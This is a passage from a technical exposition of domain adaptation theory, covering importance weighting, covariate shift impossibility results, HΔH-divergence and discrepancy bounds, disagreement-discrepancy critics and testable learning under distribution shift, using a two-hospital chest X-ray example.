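The variance is therefore large if h misclassifies films that are common at B and rare at A. Suppose that films showing a certain implant make up 0.1% of A's films and 20% of B's, so each has weight 200, and that h misclassifies 30% of them and 5% of all other films. The error at B is then 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10. A sample of 1,000 films from A contains, on average, one implant film. In 74% of such samples, h misclassifies no implant film, and the estimate is about 0.04. If it misclassifies one, that film adds 200/1,000, raising the estimate to about 0.24. The estimates average 0.10, but hardly any are close to it. Matching the precision of 400 labelled films from B would take about 53,000 labelled films from A.

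Capping the weights reduces the variance but introduces a bias. With a cap of 10, the implant films would contribute about 0.003 to the estimate instead of 0.06, and h would look much safer than it is. In work on evaluating one decision policy with data gathered under another, Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2025) note that plain importance weighting is unbiased but can have very high variance.

The problem is worse for images because small differences in many pixels multiply. In the earlier example of 1,024 independent pixels, each shifted by a tenth of its standard deviation, the average of w² under S is exp(10.24), or about 28,000, so a million labelled films from A are about as informative as 36 from B. The variance can even be infinite. If S and T are normal distributions with the same centre and T is more than 1.41 times as wide as S, the average of w² is infinite even though the two overlap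 everywhere.

Under covariate shift, the earlier bound for limited density ratios applies, so if no weight exceeds c, the error at B is at most c times the error at A. The bound can be used without films from B if someone can justify the value of c. But Ben-David (2012) points out in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* that the bound may be of little use when no classifier gets close to zero error at the source. With a source error of 0.05 and c = 10, the bound is 0.5. In the implant example, c is 200 and the bound is vacuous.

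### Why unlabelled films cannot confirm covariate shift

A test of covariate shift has to compare the probability of pneumonia given the film at A with the same probability at B, which can't be estimated without labels from B. If the ordinary hospital satisfies covariate shift, the reversed one violates it, but both supply the same data, so any test rejects covariate shift equally often at both. Breitholtz and Johansson state that nobody can verify the assumption statistically.

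Unlabelled films can show that the label shift assumption is false. If the films within each class look the same at both hospitals, B's films must be a mixture of A's pneumonia films and A's healthy films. The assumption fails if, for example, B has a kind of film that neither group contains. Covariate shift allows any distribution of films at B, so no archive of unlabelled films can refute it.

Some labels from B make a rough test possible. If 20% of older patients at A have pneumonia and 35% of older patients at B do, age group alone does not determine the probability of pneumonia. With whole images, even labels may not be enough. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) observes that when there are far more possible inputs than examples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both samples. If none does, any set of labels is consistent with some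 rule that both hospitals share. Testing then requires either assuming that similar films have similar probabilities of pneumonia or grouping the films and comparing the groups.

### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David and colleagues also prove that covariate shift is a weaker assumption than it seems. They study a learner that receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples and may use them in any way. It succeeds if, with high probability, its classifier has nearly the lowest target error in a chosen class. They consider three assumptions:

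- covariate shift;
- a small distance between the input distributions, measured only on regions where two classifiers in the class disagree;
- a small joint error λ, meaning that some classifier in the class does well on both source and target.

The last two together are enough for success. Covariate shift combined with only one of them is not, however many examples the learner has.

The proof for covariate shift and a small distance adapts the two-hospitals example. It uses 2,000 equally spaced points on a line, numbered in order. The source distribution draws at random from the odd-numbered points, which all have label 0. The target distribution draws at random from the even-numbered points, which all have label 0 in the ordinary world and label 1 in the reversed world. Each classifier in the class predicts 1 below some threshold and 0 above it.

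1. Two such classifiers disagree on an interval. Any interval contains almost equally many odd and even points, so its probability differs by at most 0.001 between source and target.
2. Covariate shift holds in both worlds, because no point has one label at the source and another at the target.
3. The learner receives the same data in both worlds. Whatever it answers on an even point is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its target errors in the two worlds add up to 1.
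4. For every possible pair of samples, its error is therefore at least 1/2 in one of the worlds. It follows that in at least one world, its error is at least 1/2 with a probability of at least 1/2.

In each world, some threshold classifier is perfect on the target. The joint error is 0 in the ordinary world and about 1 in the reversed world, but the learner cannot distinguish the two worlds.

The construction is consistent with the total variation bound, since the source and target share no points and their total variation distance is 1. But it shows why bounds that use smaller distances must assume more than covariate shift. The MMD between the odd and even points is also tiny if the kernel is much wider than the gaps. A classifier that always answers 0 makes no errors on the source, and its error on the target is 0 or 1. The MMD bound still holds because the norm it requires is enormous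 in the reversed world, as it was for the fine ripples earlier. Limiting that norm therefore assumes something about the labels as well as about h.

Ben-David and colleagues examine the assumptions of covariate shift and a small joint error with a pair of examples, which also show how reweighting can backfire. The source is uniform between 0 and 1, with labels of 1 up to 0.7, 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. The best threshold classifier for the source predicts 1 below 0.7 and 0 above it, so it errs only on the last tenth. The target lies entirely in that last tenth. If the target labels are 1, the source-trained classifier gets everything wrong, and reweighting the source examples towards the target corrects it completely. If the target labels are 0, the source-trained classifier is perfect, and reweighting makes it wrong on every target example. The joint error is at most 0.2 in both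 cases, and shrinking the last stretch can make it as small as desired.

The construction as described violates covariate shift when the target labels are 0. The proof restores covariate shift by using odd points for the source and even points for the target within the last stretch, so the learner again cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Overlap with finite samples

Both constructions violate overlap, but Ben-David and colleagues argue that the outcome would be the same if each missing point had a very small probability at the source. Suppose the source now picks an even point once in a million draws. Overlap then holds, and in principle importance weighting determines the target error exactly. But a sample of 10,000 labelled examples has only a 1% chance of containing any even point. The density ratio at these points is a million, so this is an extreme form of the implant example.

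Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that the task can remain hard even with small density ratios. Redko and colleagues give the conditions of the theorem. Covariate shift holds, and no input is more than twice as common at the target as at the source. The class contains only two classifiers, "always 0" and "always 1", and one of them is perfect on the target. A single labelled target example would show which. Without one, no learner can reach an error of at most ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ if its labelled and unlabelled samples together contain fewer than

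√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × N)

examples, where N is the number of possible inputs. With ε = δ = 0.1 and a trillion possible inputs, that is about 775,000 examples. For black-and-white images of 32 by 32 pixels, it is about 10¹⁵⁴.

An example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the source is uniform over all N inputs and the target is uniform over a secretly chosen half. Inputs in the chosen half all have one label, and the rest all have the other. A labelled source example shows an input's label but not whether it is in the chosen half, while an unlabelled target example shows only that an input is in that half. The learner can connect the two kinds of information only through an input that appears in both samples, and, as in the birthday problem, such an input is unlikely until the sample sizes approach the square root of N. The difficulty lies entirely in learning the density ratios,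 which are 2 on the chosen half and 0 elsewhere. If the learner knew them, a handful of labelled source examples would be enough.

It helps to assume that nearby inputs usually have the same label. Under this assumption, Ben-David gives a guarantee for the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the most similar source example. But the number of examples it needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions d. Redko and colleagues report a matching lower limit, with (L + 1)^d in place of N, for labelling rules on the unit cube with a slope of at most L. With 20 dimensions and L = 3, a learner still needs about 810,000 examples. But Ben-David and Urner show that in some settings most of these can be unlabelled target examples, which are usually easy to collect.

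### Overlap on the features that matter

Images from two hospitals may not overlap at all, yet classifiers often transfer between them. Aaronson and colleagues explain this by requiring overlap only on some features of the input. They assume that the true labelling rule and the classifier each depend on at most k of n features. If the source and target have the same distribution on the features that the rule or the classifier uses, a classifier that fits enough source examples has a low target error, however much the other features differ. The number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with n.

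The condition has to include the features the classifier uses, because of cases like the top-left pixel. A developer can check which features these are by inspecting or restricting the classifier. But the developer cannot confirm from unlabelled target data which features the true rule uses, because that is a fact about the labels.

### Covariate shift can fail in learned features

Even if covariate shift holds for the films, it may not hold for the features that a network learns from them, because the features may discard something that matters for the label. A small distance between the training and test distributions of those features then does not guarantee similar accuracy on both.

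Suppose that at both hospitals, 20% of standard films and 20% of bedside films show a shadow. A shadow on a standard film means pneumonia with probability 0.9. A shadow on a bedside film is usually harmless fluid, and means pneumonia with probability 0.1. Patients without a shadow are healthy. These probabilities are the same at A and B, so covariate shift holds for the films. The network keeps only one feature, whether there is a shadow, and h predicts pneumonia when there is one.

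| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of standard films | 90% | 10% |
| Share of films with a shadow | 20% | 20% |
| Probability of pneumonia given a shadow | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Error of h | 0.036 | 0.164 |

The feature has the same distribution at both hospitals, so every distance between the feature distributions is zero, yet the error rises from 0.036 to 0.164. Importance weighting on the feature gives every film a weight of 1 and so predicts an error of 0.036. Weighting on the films, with weights of 1/9 for standard films and 9 for bedside films, gives the correct 0.164.

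Covariate shift carries over to the features if they retain everything about the film that affects the probability of pneumonia, or if the mix of films behind each feature value stays the same. Training the features to look alike guarantees neither. In the worst case, the network maps A's pneumonia films and B's healthy films to the same features. If both classes are equally common, the feature distributions can then match perfectly while h is always right at A and always wrong at B. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a counterexample in which the distribution of features within each class changes between source and target, and concludes that matching features and a low source error do not guarantee a low target error. If pneumonia is more common at one hospital than at the other, matching the features can itself force errors.

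Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, ask what data a learner needs to choose the right features. They assume that at least one available feature map places target inputs close to source inputs with the same best label. In their illustrations, the inputs are points in a plane, and the learner must keep either the horizontal or the vertical coordinate. Labelled source data are enough if the wrong coordinate classifies the source badly. If both classify it well, the learner can still use unlabelled target data to rule out the wrong coordinate when some target points lie far from every source point in that coordinate. If both coordinates pass both checks but imply conflicting labels for the target, the learner needs labelled target examples, although relatively few.

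### Measuring the change in the labels

One can measure how much the labelling rule changes instead of assuming that it stays the same. An older bound adds the average difference between the two labelling rules, |f_S(x) − f_T(x)|, to the source error and a distance between the input distributions. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, object that this difference is undefined for a film that occurs at only one hospital. A's labelling rule can take any value on films that A never produces, and no sample from A will determine that value.

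They solve this by comparing labels across pairs of similar films. They pair A's films with B's much as the Wasserstein distance does, but add a small penalty that spreads each film over several partners and makes the best pairing unique. The input shift, D_X, is the average distance between paired films plus the penalty. The label shift, D_Y, is the average Wasserstein distance between the label distributions of paired films. D_Y is well defined even if the hospitals have no films in common.

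The bound follows from the pairing, as the Wasserstein bound did, with an extra term for the labels. If the loss changes at a rate of at most K with the true label and at most K′ with the classifier's output, and the output changes at a rate of at most L with the film, then

target loss ≤ source loss + K′L × D_X + K × D_Y.

The 0-1 loss jumps between 0 and 1, so it has no finite K′ when the output is a continuous score. For two classes, one can instead use as the loss the absolute difference between the label (0 or 1) and the predicted probability of pneumonia, for which K and K′ are both 1. Every mistake then has a loss of at least 1/2, so the error is at most twice the average loss. If the average loss at A is 0.05, L × D_X is 0.03 and D_Y is 0.04, the average loss at B is at most 0.12 and the error there is at most 0.24.

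Estimating D_Y requires labelled films from both hospitals, because the estimator averages the differences between the labels of paired films. Random variation in the labels inflates the estimate. If every film at both hospitals has a 10% probability of pneumonia, the labelling is the same at both, but paired labels still differ 18% of the time. Chen and Xia prove that this excess is limited by the error of the best possible predictor and is zero when the film determines the label.

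The obvious sample estimate of D_X is far too high when the data have many dimensions, and its bias shrinks only like n^(−1/d). Halving the bias in 20 dimensions would take about a million times as much data. Chen and Xia split each hospital's sample in half and use the distance between the halves to correct for the bias. They prove that the estimates concentrate once the samples are large enough, but their theorems give no threshold for the sample size. The computed number is therefore an estimate of the bound and can fall below the true bound.

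Hospital B could use the same labelled films to measure h's accuracy directly, with far fewer assumptions. Unlike a direct measurement, the bound splits the possible loss into a part due to the films and a part due to the labels. The two shifts also do not depend on h, so B can reuse them for any classifier whose sensitivity L is known.

Chen and Xia tested the bound on a regression task, predicting the temperature at which mutated enzymes change state. They trained a small network on the largest of 180 enzyme families and applied it to each of the other 179, using labelled examples from every family to estimate the shifts. The test errors were generally just below the estimated bounds.

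## How do these bounds compare with classical domain adaptation theory?

The bounds so far limit how much the accuracy of one given classifier can change. Classical domain adaptation bounds hold at once for every classifier in some class H, such as all linear classifiers, so a developer can use them before choosing a classifier. They combine everything unknown about the target labels into one number, the joint error λ. The theory goes back to *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), in which Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues asked when a classifier trained on one distribution can be adapted for use on another. The best-known version of the bound is in *A theory of learning from different domains*, which they wrote with two others.

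### Two uses of the triangle inequality

Assume two classes. Write dis_S(g, g′) for the probability that classifiers g and g′ give different answers on a film from hospital A, and dis_T(g, g′) for the same probability at hospital B. If some classifier g in H had produced the labels, the films that h gets wrong would be exactly those on which h and g disagree. Nobody knows which g that would be, so Ben-David and colleagues take the worst pair:

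d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 × sup over g, g′ in H of |dis_S(g, g′) − dis_T(g, g′)|.

This is the HΔH-divergence. The simpler H-divergence uses the probability that one classifier outputs 1 instead of the probability that two classifiers disagree. If H consists of thresholds on a line, the H-divergence compares the share of each distribution below a point, and the HΔH-divergence compares the share in an interval. A developer can approximate the H-divergence by training a classifier from H to distinguish source from target examples, but the proof requires the HΔH-divergence.

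Real labels may not follow any classifier in H. The proof therefore uses h*, the classifier in H with the smallest sum of source and target error. This sum is λ = err_S(h*) + err_T(h*).

1. If h is wrong about a film from B, then either h* is wrong about it too or h and h* disagree. Hence err_T(h) ≤ err_T(h*) + dis_T(h, h*).
2. h and h* are one of the pairs in the definition of the divergence, so dis_T(h, h*) ≤ dis_S(h, h*) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T).
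3. If h and h* disagree about a film from A, at least one of them is wrong. Hence dis_S(h, h*) ≤ err_S(h) + err_S(h*).

Adding these up gives

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ.

If h has an error of 0.05 at hospital A, half the divergence is 0.04 and λ is 0.03, the error at B is at most 0.12. Only step 2 compares the two hospitals. Steps 1 and 3 apply the triangle inequality through h*, and each adds one of the two errors that make up λ.

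The bound does not assume covariate shift, because λ accounts for changes in the labelling. The reversed hospital, B, has the same films as A but the opposite diagnosis for each, so any prediction that is right at A is wrong at B, and λ is 1. The impossibility theorems described earlier show that assuming covariate shift cannot replace a small λ here.

Estimating λ requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues treat it as negligible in their experiments on Amazon product reviews, because a single classifier that gives weight to words of praise and complaint should work for both books and kitchenware.

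The divergence itself needs only unlabelled data, but it may need a lot. With m′ unlabelled examples from each distribution, the bound gains a sampling term of

4 √((2v log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′),

where v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. The reviews have 1,600 word features, so v is 1,601 for linear classifiers, and the sampling term falls to 0.05 only with about 420 million reviews of each kind. Ben-David and colleagues had between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type and say that their data are far too few for meaningful numbers.

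They instead use the theory to guide training, where one wants a bound for all of H. A developer with a few labelled target examples and many labelled source examples has to decide how much weight to give each set. In a case modelled on the reviews, their analysis implies that once there are about 3,130 labelled target examples, the developer should ignore the source data, even if there is an infinite amount of it.

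### The discrepancy distance

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Domain Adaptation*, extend the idea to other losses. Their discrepancy distance is the largest change in the average loss between two functions in H:

disc_L(S, T) = max over g, g′ in H of |E_S[L(g(x), g′(x))] − E_T[L(g(x), g′(x))]|.

For the 0-1 loss this is half the HΔH-divergence. Their bound also treats the labels differently. Let h_S and h_T be the classifiers in H with the lowest error at the source and at the target. Going from h to h_T at the target, crossing to the source, and then going through h_S gives

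err_T(h) ≤ err_T(h_T) + disc(S, T) + dis_S(h, h_S) + dis_S(h_S, h_T).

The new bound can be tighter even when there is no shift. Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong at random at both hospitals and that h is the best possible classifier, with an error of 0.10. Then λ is 0.20, and the bound of Ben-David and colleagues is 0.30. The last three terms of the new bound are zero, so it equals h's actual error of 0.10. Mansour and colleagues point out that the older bound can contain three error terms where theirs has one.

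The comparison can also go the other way. Suppose one classifier in H errs on 1% of films at each hospital, while the best classifier for B makes no mistakes at B but errs on 40% of A's films. Then λ is at most 0.02, but the distance between h_S and h_T at the source is at least 0.39. Estimating err_T(h_T) also requires target labels, as estimating λ does.

The proof works for any symmetric loss that satisfies the triangle inequality, such as the absolute error. The squared error does not satisfy it, because the squared error between 0 and 2 is 4, while the squared errors between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2 add up to only 2. Mansour and colleagues cover the squared error in separate theorems for kernel methods.

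For the squared loss, the discrepancy is similar to the MMD. If H is the set of linear functions w·x with w of length at most 1, the difference between two of them is a linear function u·x with u of length at most 2. The discrepancy is therefore four times the largest change, along any single direction, in the average squared projection of the inputs. The MMD with the kernel (x·x′)² is the square root of the sum of the squares of these changes along all the principal directions, so the discrepancy is at most 4 × MMD. It is smaller when the shift is spread over many directions, because a single pair of linear functions measures the change along only one of them.

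Redko and colleagues note that the two theories also handle finite samples differently. Mansour and colleagues use the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well functions in H can fit random noise on the sample. It can give a smaller sampling term than the VC dimension, which does not depend on the data.

Mansour and colleagues also propose reweighting the source examples before training to reduce the discrepancy. For thresholds on a line, each source point gets a weight proportional to the number of target points between it and the next source point. Reweighting can't help where there are no source points. If an interval holds 10% of the target sample and none of the source sample, the discrepancy stays at 0.10 or more. Stavropoulos warns that reweighting also changes λ, possibly by a lot, and nobody can detect this without target labels.

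### Five points of comparison

The table compares the versions of the bounds that use the distance between input distributions. In this form, the total variation and MMD bounds assume covariate shift, while the classical bound accounts for changes in labelling through λ.

| | Total variation | MMD | HΔH-divergence or discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions the distance ranges over | All events | Functions of norm at most 1 in the kernel's space | Regions where two classifiers in H disagree |
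| Classifiers covered | Every classifier | Those whose error rate r has a known norm, apart from a constant and a small remainder | Every classifier in H |
| Dependence on λ | None | None, but the norm restricts the labels too | λ is added in full |
| Computation for neural networks | A trained source-versus-target classifier gives a lower limit only | Easy for the distance, hard for the norm | Intractable in general; training gives a lower limit only |
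| Estimation without target labels | Not in general | The distance, but not the norm | The distance, given enough data, but not λ |

Half the HΔH-divergence is at most the total variation distance, because total variation is the largest difference in probability over all events, and half the divergence is the largest over only those events where two classifiers in H disagree. Under covariate shift, the classical bound can therefore be looser than the total variation bound only because of λ. But for large networks it may be no tighter. If H contains a classifier that always outputs 0 and the network that could tell Mount Sinai X-rays from NIH X-rays almost without error, the two disagree on almost all the X-rays from one source and almost none from the other, so half the divergence is nearly 1.

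Computing the HΔH-divergence means searching over all pairs of classifiers in H. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) reports that all known algorithms take exponential time even for halfspaces, which are classifiers that split the input space with a flat boundary. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) gives the first proof that computing the discrepancy is hard in general. The usual substitute is to train a classifier to distinguish source data from target data. This can understate even the H-divergence, which is no larger than the HΔH-divergence when H has the usual linear form.

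### Each bound can be the tightest

Three small examples on a line show how the ranking changes. H consists of the classifiers that output 1 below some threshold and 0 above it.

- **Coarse mistakes.** The source is uniform between 0 and 1, and the target has the rippled density 1 + cos(20πx). The true label switches from 1 to 0 at 0.5, but h switches at 0.6, so h is wrong between 0.5 and 0.6.
- **Mistakes that follow the ripples.** The distributions are the same, but the true label is 1 wherever the cosine is positive, and h always answers 0.
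- **Smooth label noise.** The source uses the odd-numbered and the target the even-numbered of 2,000 equally spaced points between 0 and 1. The probability that the label is 1 is 0.2 + 0.1x, and h always answers 0.

The MMD limits use the blurring construction from earlier with a very narrow Gaussian kernel in the first two cases and a linear kernel in the third. All limits use exact distances, without sampling error.

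| | Coarse mistakes | Mistakes that follow the ripples | Smooth label noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Actual target error | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Limit from total variation | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.25 |
| Limit from MMD | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Limit from HΔH-divergence and λ | 0.13 | 1.21 | 0.75 |

In the first case, any two thresholds disagree on an interval, over which the ripples nearly cancel, and λ is zero. In the second, no threshold classifier approximates the true rule well, so λ is 0.68. The total variation bound is exact there because the target adds probability precisely where h is wrong. In the third, the distributions share no points, so the total variation bound is useless, and the noise makes λ about 0.50. The MMD bound is nearly exact because the error rate changes slowly along the line and so has a small norm.

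The bound of Mansour and colleagues is also about 0.25 in the third case. But h is the best threshold classifier there, so the first term of their bound is the target error of h, which is what hospital B wants to know.

### Training one critic

Hospital B needs a guarantee for the classifier it has, not for every classifier in H. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore keep h fixed and search only for its opponent. They define the disagreement discrepancy of h and a critic h′ as

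Δ(h, h′) = dis_T(h, h′) − dis_S(h, h′).

Assume that one rule y* gives the correct labels at both hospitals. Then err_T(h) = err_S(h) + Δ(h, y*) by definition. The rule y* is unknown at B, so the critic described earlier, trained to make this difference large, stands in for it. The assumption is that Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, h′). Under this assumption, with probability at least 1 − δ,

err_T(h) ≤ êrr_S(h) + Δ̂(h, h′) + √((n_S + 4n_T) log(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)),

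where the hats mark averages over held-out samples of n_S source and n_T target examples. Suppose h has an error of 0.05 at A and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of A's films and 15% of B's. With 10,000 films from each hospital and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.034, or about 0.20. With only 68 target examples, as in some of their tests, the sampling term alone is at least 0.18.

The critic is a linear function of the network's learned features or of its logits, the raw scores it gives each class. If y* were also such a function and training found the best critic, the assumption would hold automatically. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that it is plausible even when these conditions fail, because the critic, unlike y*, is chosen to make h look bad. Experiments by others also suggest that a simple function of a network's features can often label shifted data well. However, Rosenfeld and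 Garg point out that the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. The theorem therefore restates the bound in a form that one can judge, rather than deriving it from a weaker assumption.

With h fixed, the discrepancy can't exceed half the HΔH-divergence, and it is often much smaller. Rosenfeld and Garg illustrate this with linear classifiers on circles and squares in a plane. A straight line separates source from target perfectly, so the HΔH-divergence takes its largest value and the classical bound is vacuous. But a linear critic that agrees with h on the source can tilt its boundary only far enough to disagree with h on about half of the target, so the discrepancy bound guarantees an accuracy of about 50%.

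The next table breaks down the benchmark results summarised earlier, with δ = 0.01. Coverage is the share of cases in which the true error did not exceed the predicted error. ATC and COT estimate the error without a guarantee. ATC picks a confidence threshold on source data and predicts the target error from the share of target examples whose confidence falls below it.

| Method | Coverage, ordinary features | Mean absolute error | Coverage, adversarial features | Mean absolute error |
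|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 30.0% | 0.067 | 18.3% | 0.084 |
| COT | 25.6% | 0.069 | 18.3% | 0.081 |
| Critic on features | 100% | 0.281 | 100% | 0.192 |
| Critic on logits | 98.9% | 0.150 | 75.0% | 0.094 |
| Critic on logits, no sampling term | 75.6% | 0.083 | 41.7% | 0.064 |

A less flexible critic finds less disagreement, so using the logits gives a tighter bound than using the features. But when Rosenfeld and Garg restricted the critic to a few principal components of the features, the bound eventually fell below the true error. They also shifted or rescaled the other methods' estimates to raise their coverage. On new datasets, the adjusted estimates fell just short of the target coverage, and their mean absolute error was higher than the critic's.

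### How adversarial training misleads the critic

The last two columns of that table concern networks trained with DANN and CDAN, two methods that make source and target features hard to tell apart. Any critic can serve as a source-versus-target classifier. Guess "source" where h and h′ agree and "target" where they disagree. On equal numbers of source and target examples, the accuracy of this guess is

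½ [(1 − dis_S(h, h′)) + dis_T(h, h′)] = (1 + Δ(h, h′)) / 2.

If training has made the features so similar that no such classifier exceeds 52% accuracy, then no critic can achieve a discrepancy above 0.04. But the true rise in error can be much larger. In the worst case described earlier, matched features leave h always right at A and always wrong at B, yet a critic that takes only the features as input has a discrepancy of zero. The argument for the assumption fails here because the true rule is no longer a function of the features.

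Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this failure before testing for it. When the logit version overstated accuracy on these networks, the average error was 5 percentage points, compared with about 10 for ATC and COT.

### Later work on the critic

Mishra and Liu noticed that the critic's training objectives conflict wherever source and target overlap, because it is trained to both agree and disagree with h on the same kind of input. In practice, this makes it disagree more than necessary. Their method, ODD, first trains a classifier to distinguish source from target, then weights each target example by the probability that it comes from the target. Inputs that are also common in the source then do little to push the critic toward disagreement.

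The change also assumes that, within the overlap, h errs no more often on the target than on the source. On ordinary features, the logit version had a lower mean absolute error than the original method (0.119 against 0.153), but also lower coverage (93.4% against 98.9%). With δ = 0.01, coverage would ideally be 99%. Mishra and Liu suspect that the method sometimes overestimates the overlap. They also state a general form of the original bound that adds λ when the two hospitals label differently.

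A second problem is how the critic is trained. The count of disagreements has no useful gradient, so training minimises a smooth loss instead. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that, with more than two classes, minimising Rosenfeld and Garg's loss is not guaranteed to maximise the discrepancy, even with unlimited data and a critic of unlimited capacity.

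The problem arises for inputs that are slightly more common at the target than at the source. Suppose there are ten classes and a region has probability 0.16 at the source and 0.20 at the target. The best critic disagrees with h there, which adds 0.04 to the discrepancy. But the loss is lowest when the critic agrees with h, as it is for any region whose source probability is between 56% and 100% of its target probability. The computed discrepancy is therefore 0.04 too small, and the bound may be too small as well.

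Marchant and colleagues propose the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the critic assigns to h's prediction, and present a proof that this loss avoids the problem for any number of classes. That result seems to need a further condition. In the same region, the combined loss on source and target is lowest at p = 0.8/1.8 = 0.444, regardless of how the critic divides the remaining 0.556. If the critic spreads this evenly over the nine other classes, h's prediction is still the most probable class, so the critic's prediction matches h's.

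The new loss works better in practice. In almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model, it found the larger of the two discrepancies. When the researchers altered half the target images to widen the gap between the bound and the true error, it beat both earlier losses every time. But with either loss, the bounds failed more often than a small δ allows. The 130 cases include adversarially trained networks, which Rosenfeld and Garg had left out when they found a failure rate within δ.

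### Learners that may refuse

Better training cannot remove a basic weakness of the critic: it finds a discrepancy, not necessarily the largest one. Chandrasekaran and colleagues study what is essentially the same quantity, under the name of localized discrepancy, and look for tests that certify an upper limit on it. Their work belongs to testable learning with distribution shift, which Klivans and colleagues introduced. The learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples, and it may refuse to answer. It must meet two conditions with high probability:

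- **Soundness.** If it accepts, its classifier has a target error of at most ε when some classifier in H labels both distributions perfectly. In general, the limit is a constant times λ, plus ε.
- **Completeness.** If the source and target inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

Klivans and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every learner has error at least proportional to λ. The target distribution can be anything, but the source inputs must follow a known, convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian.

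One of their methods compares moments, the averages of products of input variables. If two functions f and g are polynomials, then (f − g)² is also a polynomial, so its average barely changes between source and target when the relevant moments match. A classifier is not a polynomial, but for many classes of classifiers, each one can be bounded above and below by polynomials whose average squared difference is small on the source. That squared difference is itself a polynomial, so its average stays small on the target when the moments match. The learner rejects if the moments differ noticeably. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the source labels and predicts its sign.

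Unlike the moment bounds of Zellinger and colleagues, this method restricts only the classifier and the source distribution, and uses a test to check the target distribution. The drawback is the number of moments. For 32-by-32-pixel images, there are about 46 billion products of up to four pixels.

A second method suits halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. The learner locates the boundary so precisely that only inputs in a thin wedge have uncertain labels, and then checks that few target inputs fall in the wedge. Klivans and colleagues combine the two methods for general halfspaces and Gaussian source inputs. With d input variables and noise-free labels, the combined method runs in time d^O(log(1/ε)).

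Certification can be much harder than learning. Without a shift, known algorithms learn convex sets under a d-dimensional Gaussian in time that grows roughly like 2^√d for a fixed accuracy. Klivans and colleagues prove that any testable learner for convex sets needs time that grows like 2^(cd) for some constant c > 0.

Completeness is a weak guarantee because it lets the learner reject the target after any shift, however harmless. Chandrasekaran and colleagues strengthen it for some classes, including intersections of halfspaces. Their learners must also accept targets far from the source, as long as the inputs are neither too spread out nor too crowded near a boundary. The researchers also separate training from testing, so a hospital could test a classifier that someone else had trained. With their general tester, the guaranteed error has close to the best possible dependence on λ.

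*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks that predict numbers. If the labels are unbounded, the target can contain a huge value too rare for any sample to reveal, so the error cannot be made arbitrarily small even when the average squared label is bounded. This problem does not arise for accuracy, and bounding any higher moment of the labels avoids it.

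### Replacing the source error with multiaccuracy

The guarantees above have an awkward feature when nothing has shifted. If the lowest error in H is 0.10 and the two distributions are the same, λ is 0.20. The standard guarantee adds the lowest source error to λ, so it promises only 0.30, three times what ordinary learning achieves. Stavropoulos removes the extra term with a new measure, the shift multiaccuracy error:

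SMAE(h) = sup over f in H of [dis_T(h, f) − err_S(f)].

It is small if, for every f in H, h disagrees with f at the target hardly more often than the source labels do at the source. Hospital B can estimate the first term from its unlabelled films, and hospital A can estimate the second from its labelled ones. Applying the definition to h* gives the bound in two steps:

err_T(h) ≤ err_T(h*) + dis_T(h, h*) ≤ err_T(h*) + err_S(h*) + SMAE(h) = λ + SMAE(h).

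For a fixed h, the SMAE bound is never worse than the classical bound, because the triangle inequality implies that SMAE(h) is at most err_S(h) plus the largest disagreement discrepancy that any critic in H achieves. The improvement over the classical bound comes from training h to make SMAE(h) small, which may require a classifier that answers partly at random.

A predictor with a better guarantee can be less accurate. Suppose again that there is no shift and that 10% of labels are wrong at random. A predictor that gives the correct answer 90% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise behaves just like the labels, so its SMAE is 0. Its error is guaranteed to be at most 0.20 and is actually 0.18. The best ordinary classifier has an error of only 0.10, but if H also contains the opposite of every classifier, the best classifier's SMAE is 0.10 and its error is only guaranteed to be at most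 0.30.

Stavropoulos uses the measure mainly to redefine testable learning. A learner that accepts must now have an SMAE of at most ε, so its target error is at most λ + ε. Without a shift, this means finding a multiaccurate predictor, and an earlier result converts any efficient method for doing so into one for finding a nearly optimal classifier. The new kind of testable learning is therefore at least as hard as ordinary learning with noisy labels, and the known limits on ordinary learning carry over. For halfspaces and Gaussian source inputs, the running time of any algorithm that uses only approximate averages over the data must grow at least like d^(c/ε) for some constant c. The best known method takes d^(1/ε²), up to constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent.

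## When does a distance show that accuracy cannot be high?

The earlier upper bound on accuracy, acc_T(h) ≤ acc_S(h) + d, excludes nothing once the distance d reaches the source error. If h has an accuracy of 95% at hospital A and the distance to hospital B is 0.10, the upper bound on its accuracy at B is 105%. At a distance of 0.04, the bound excludes only accuracies above 99%.

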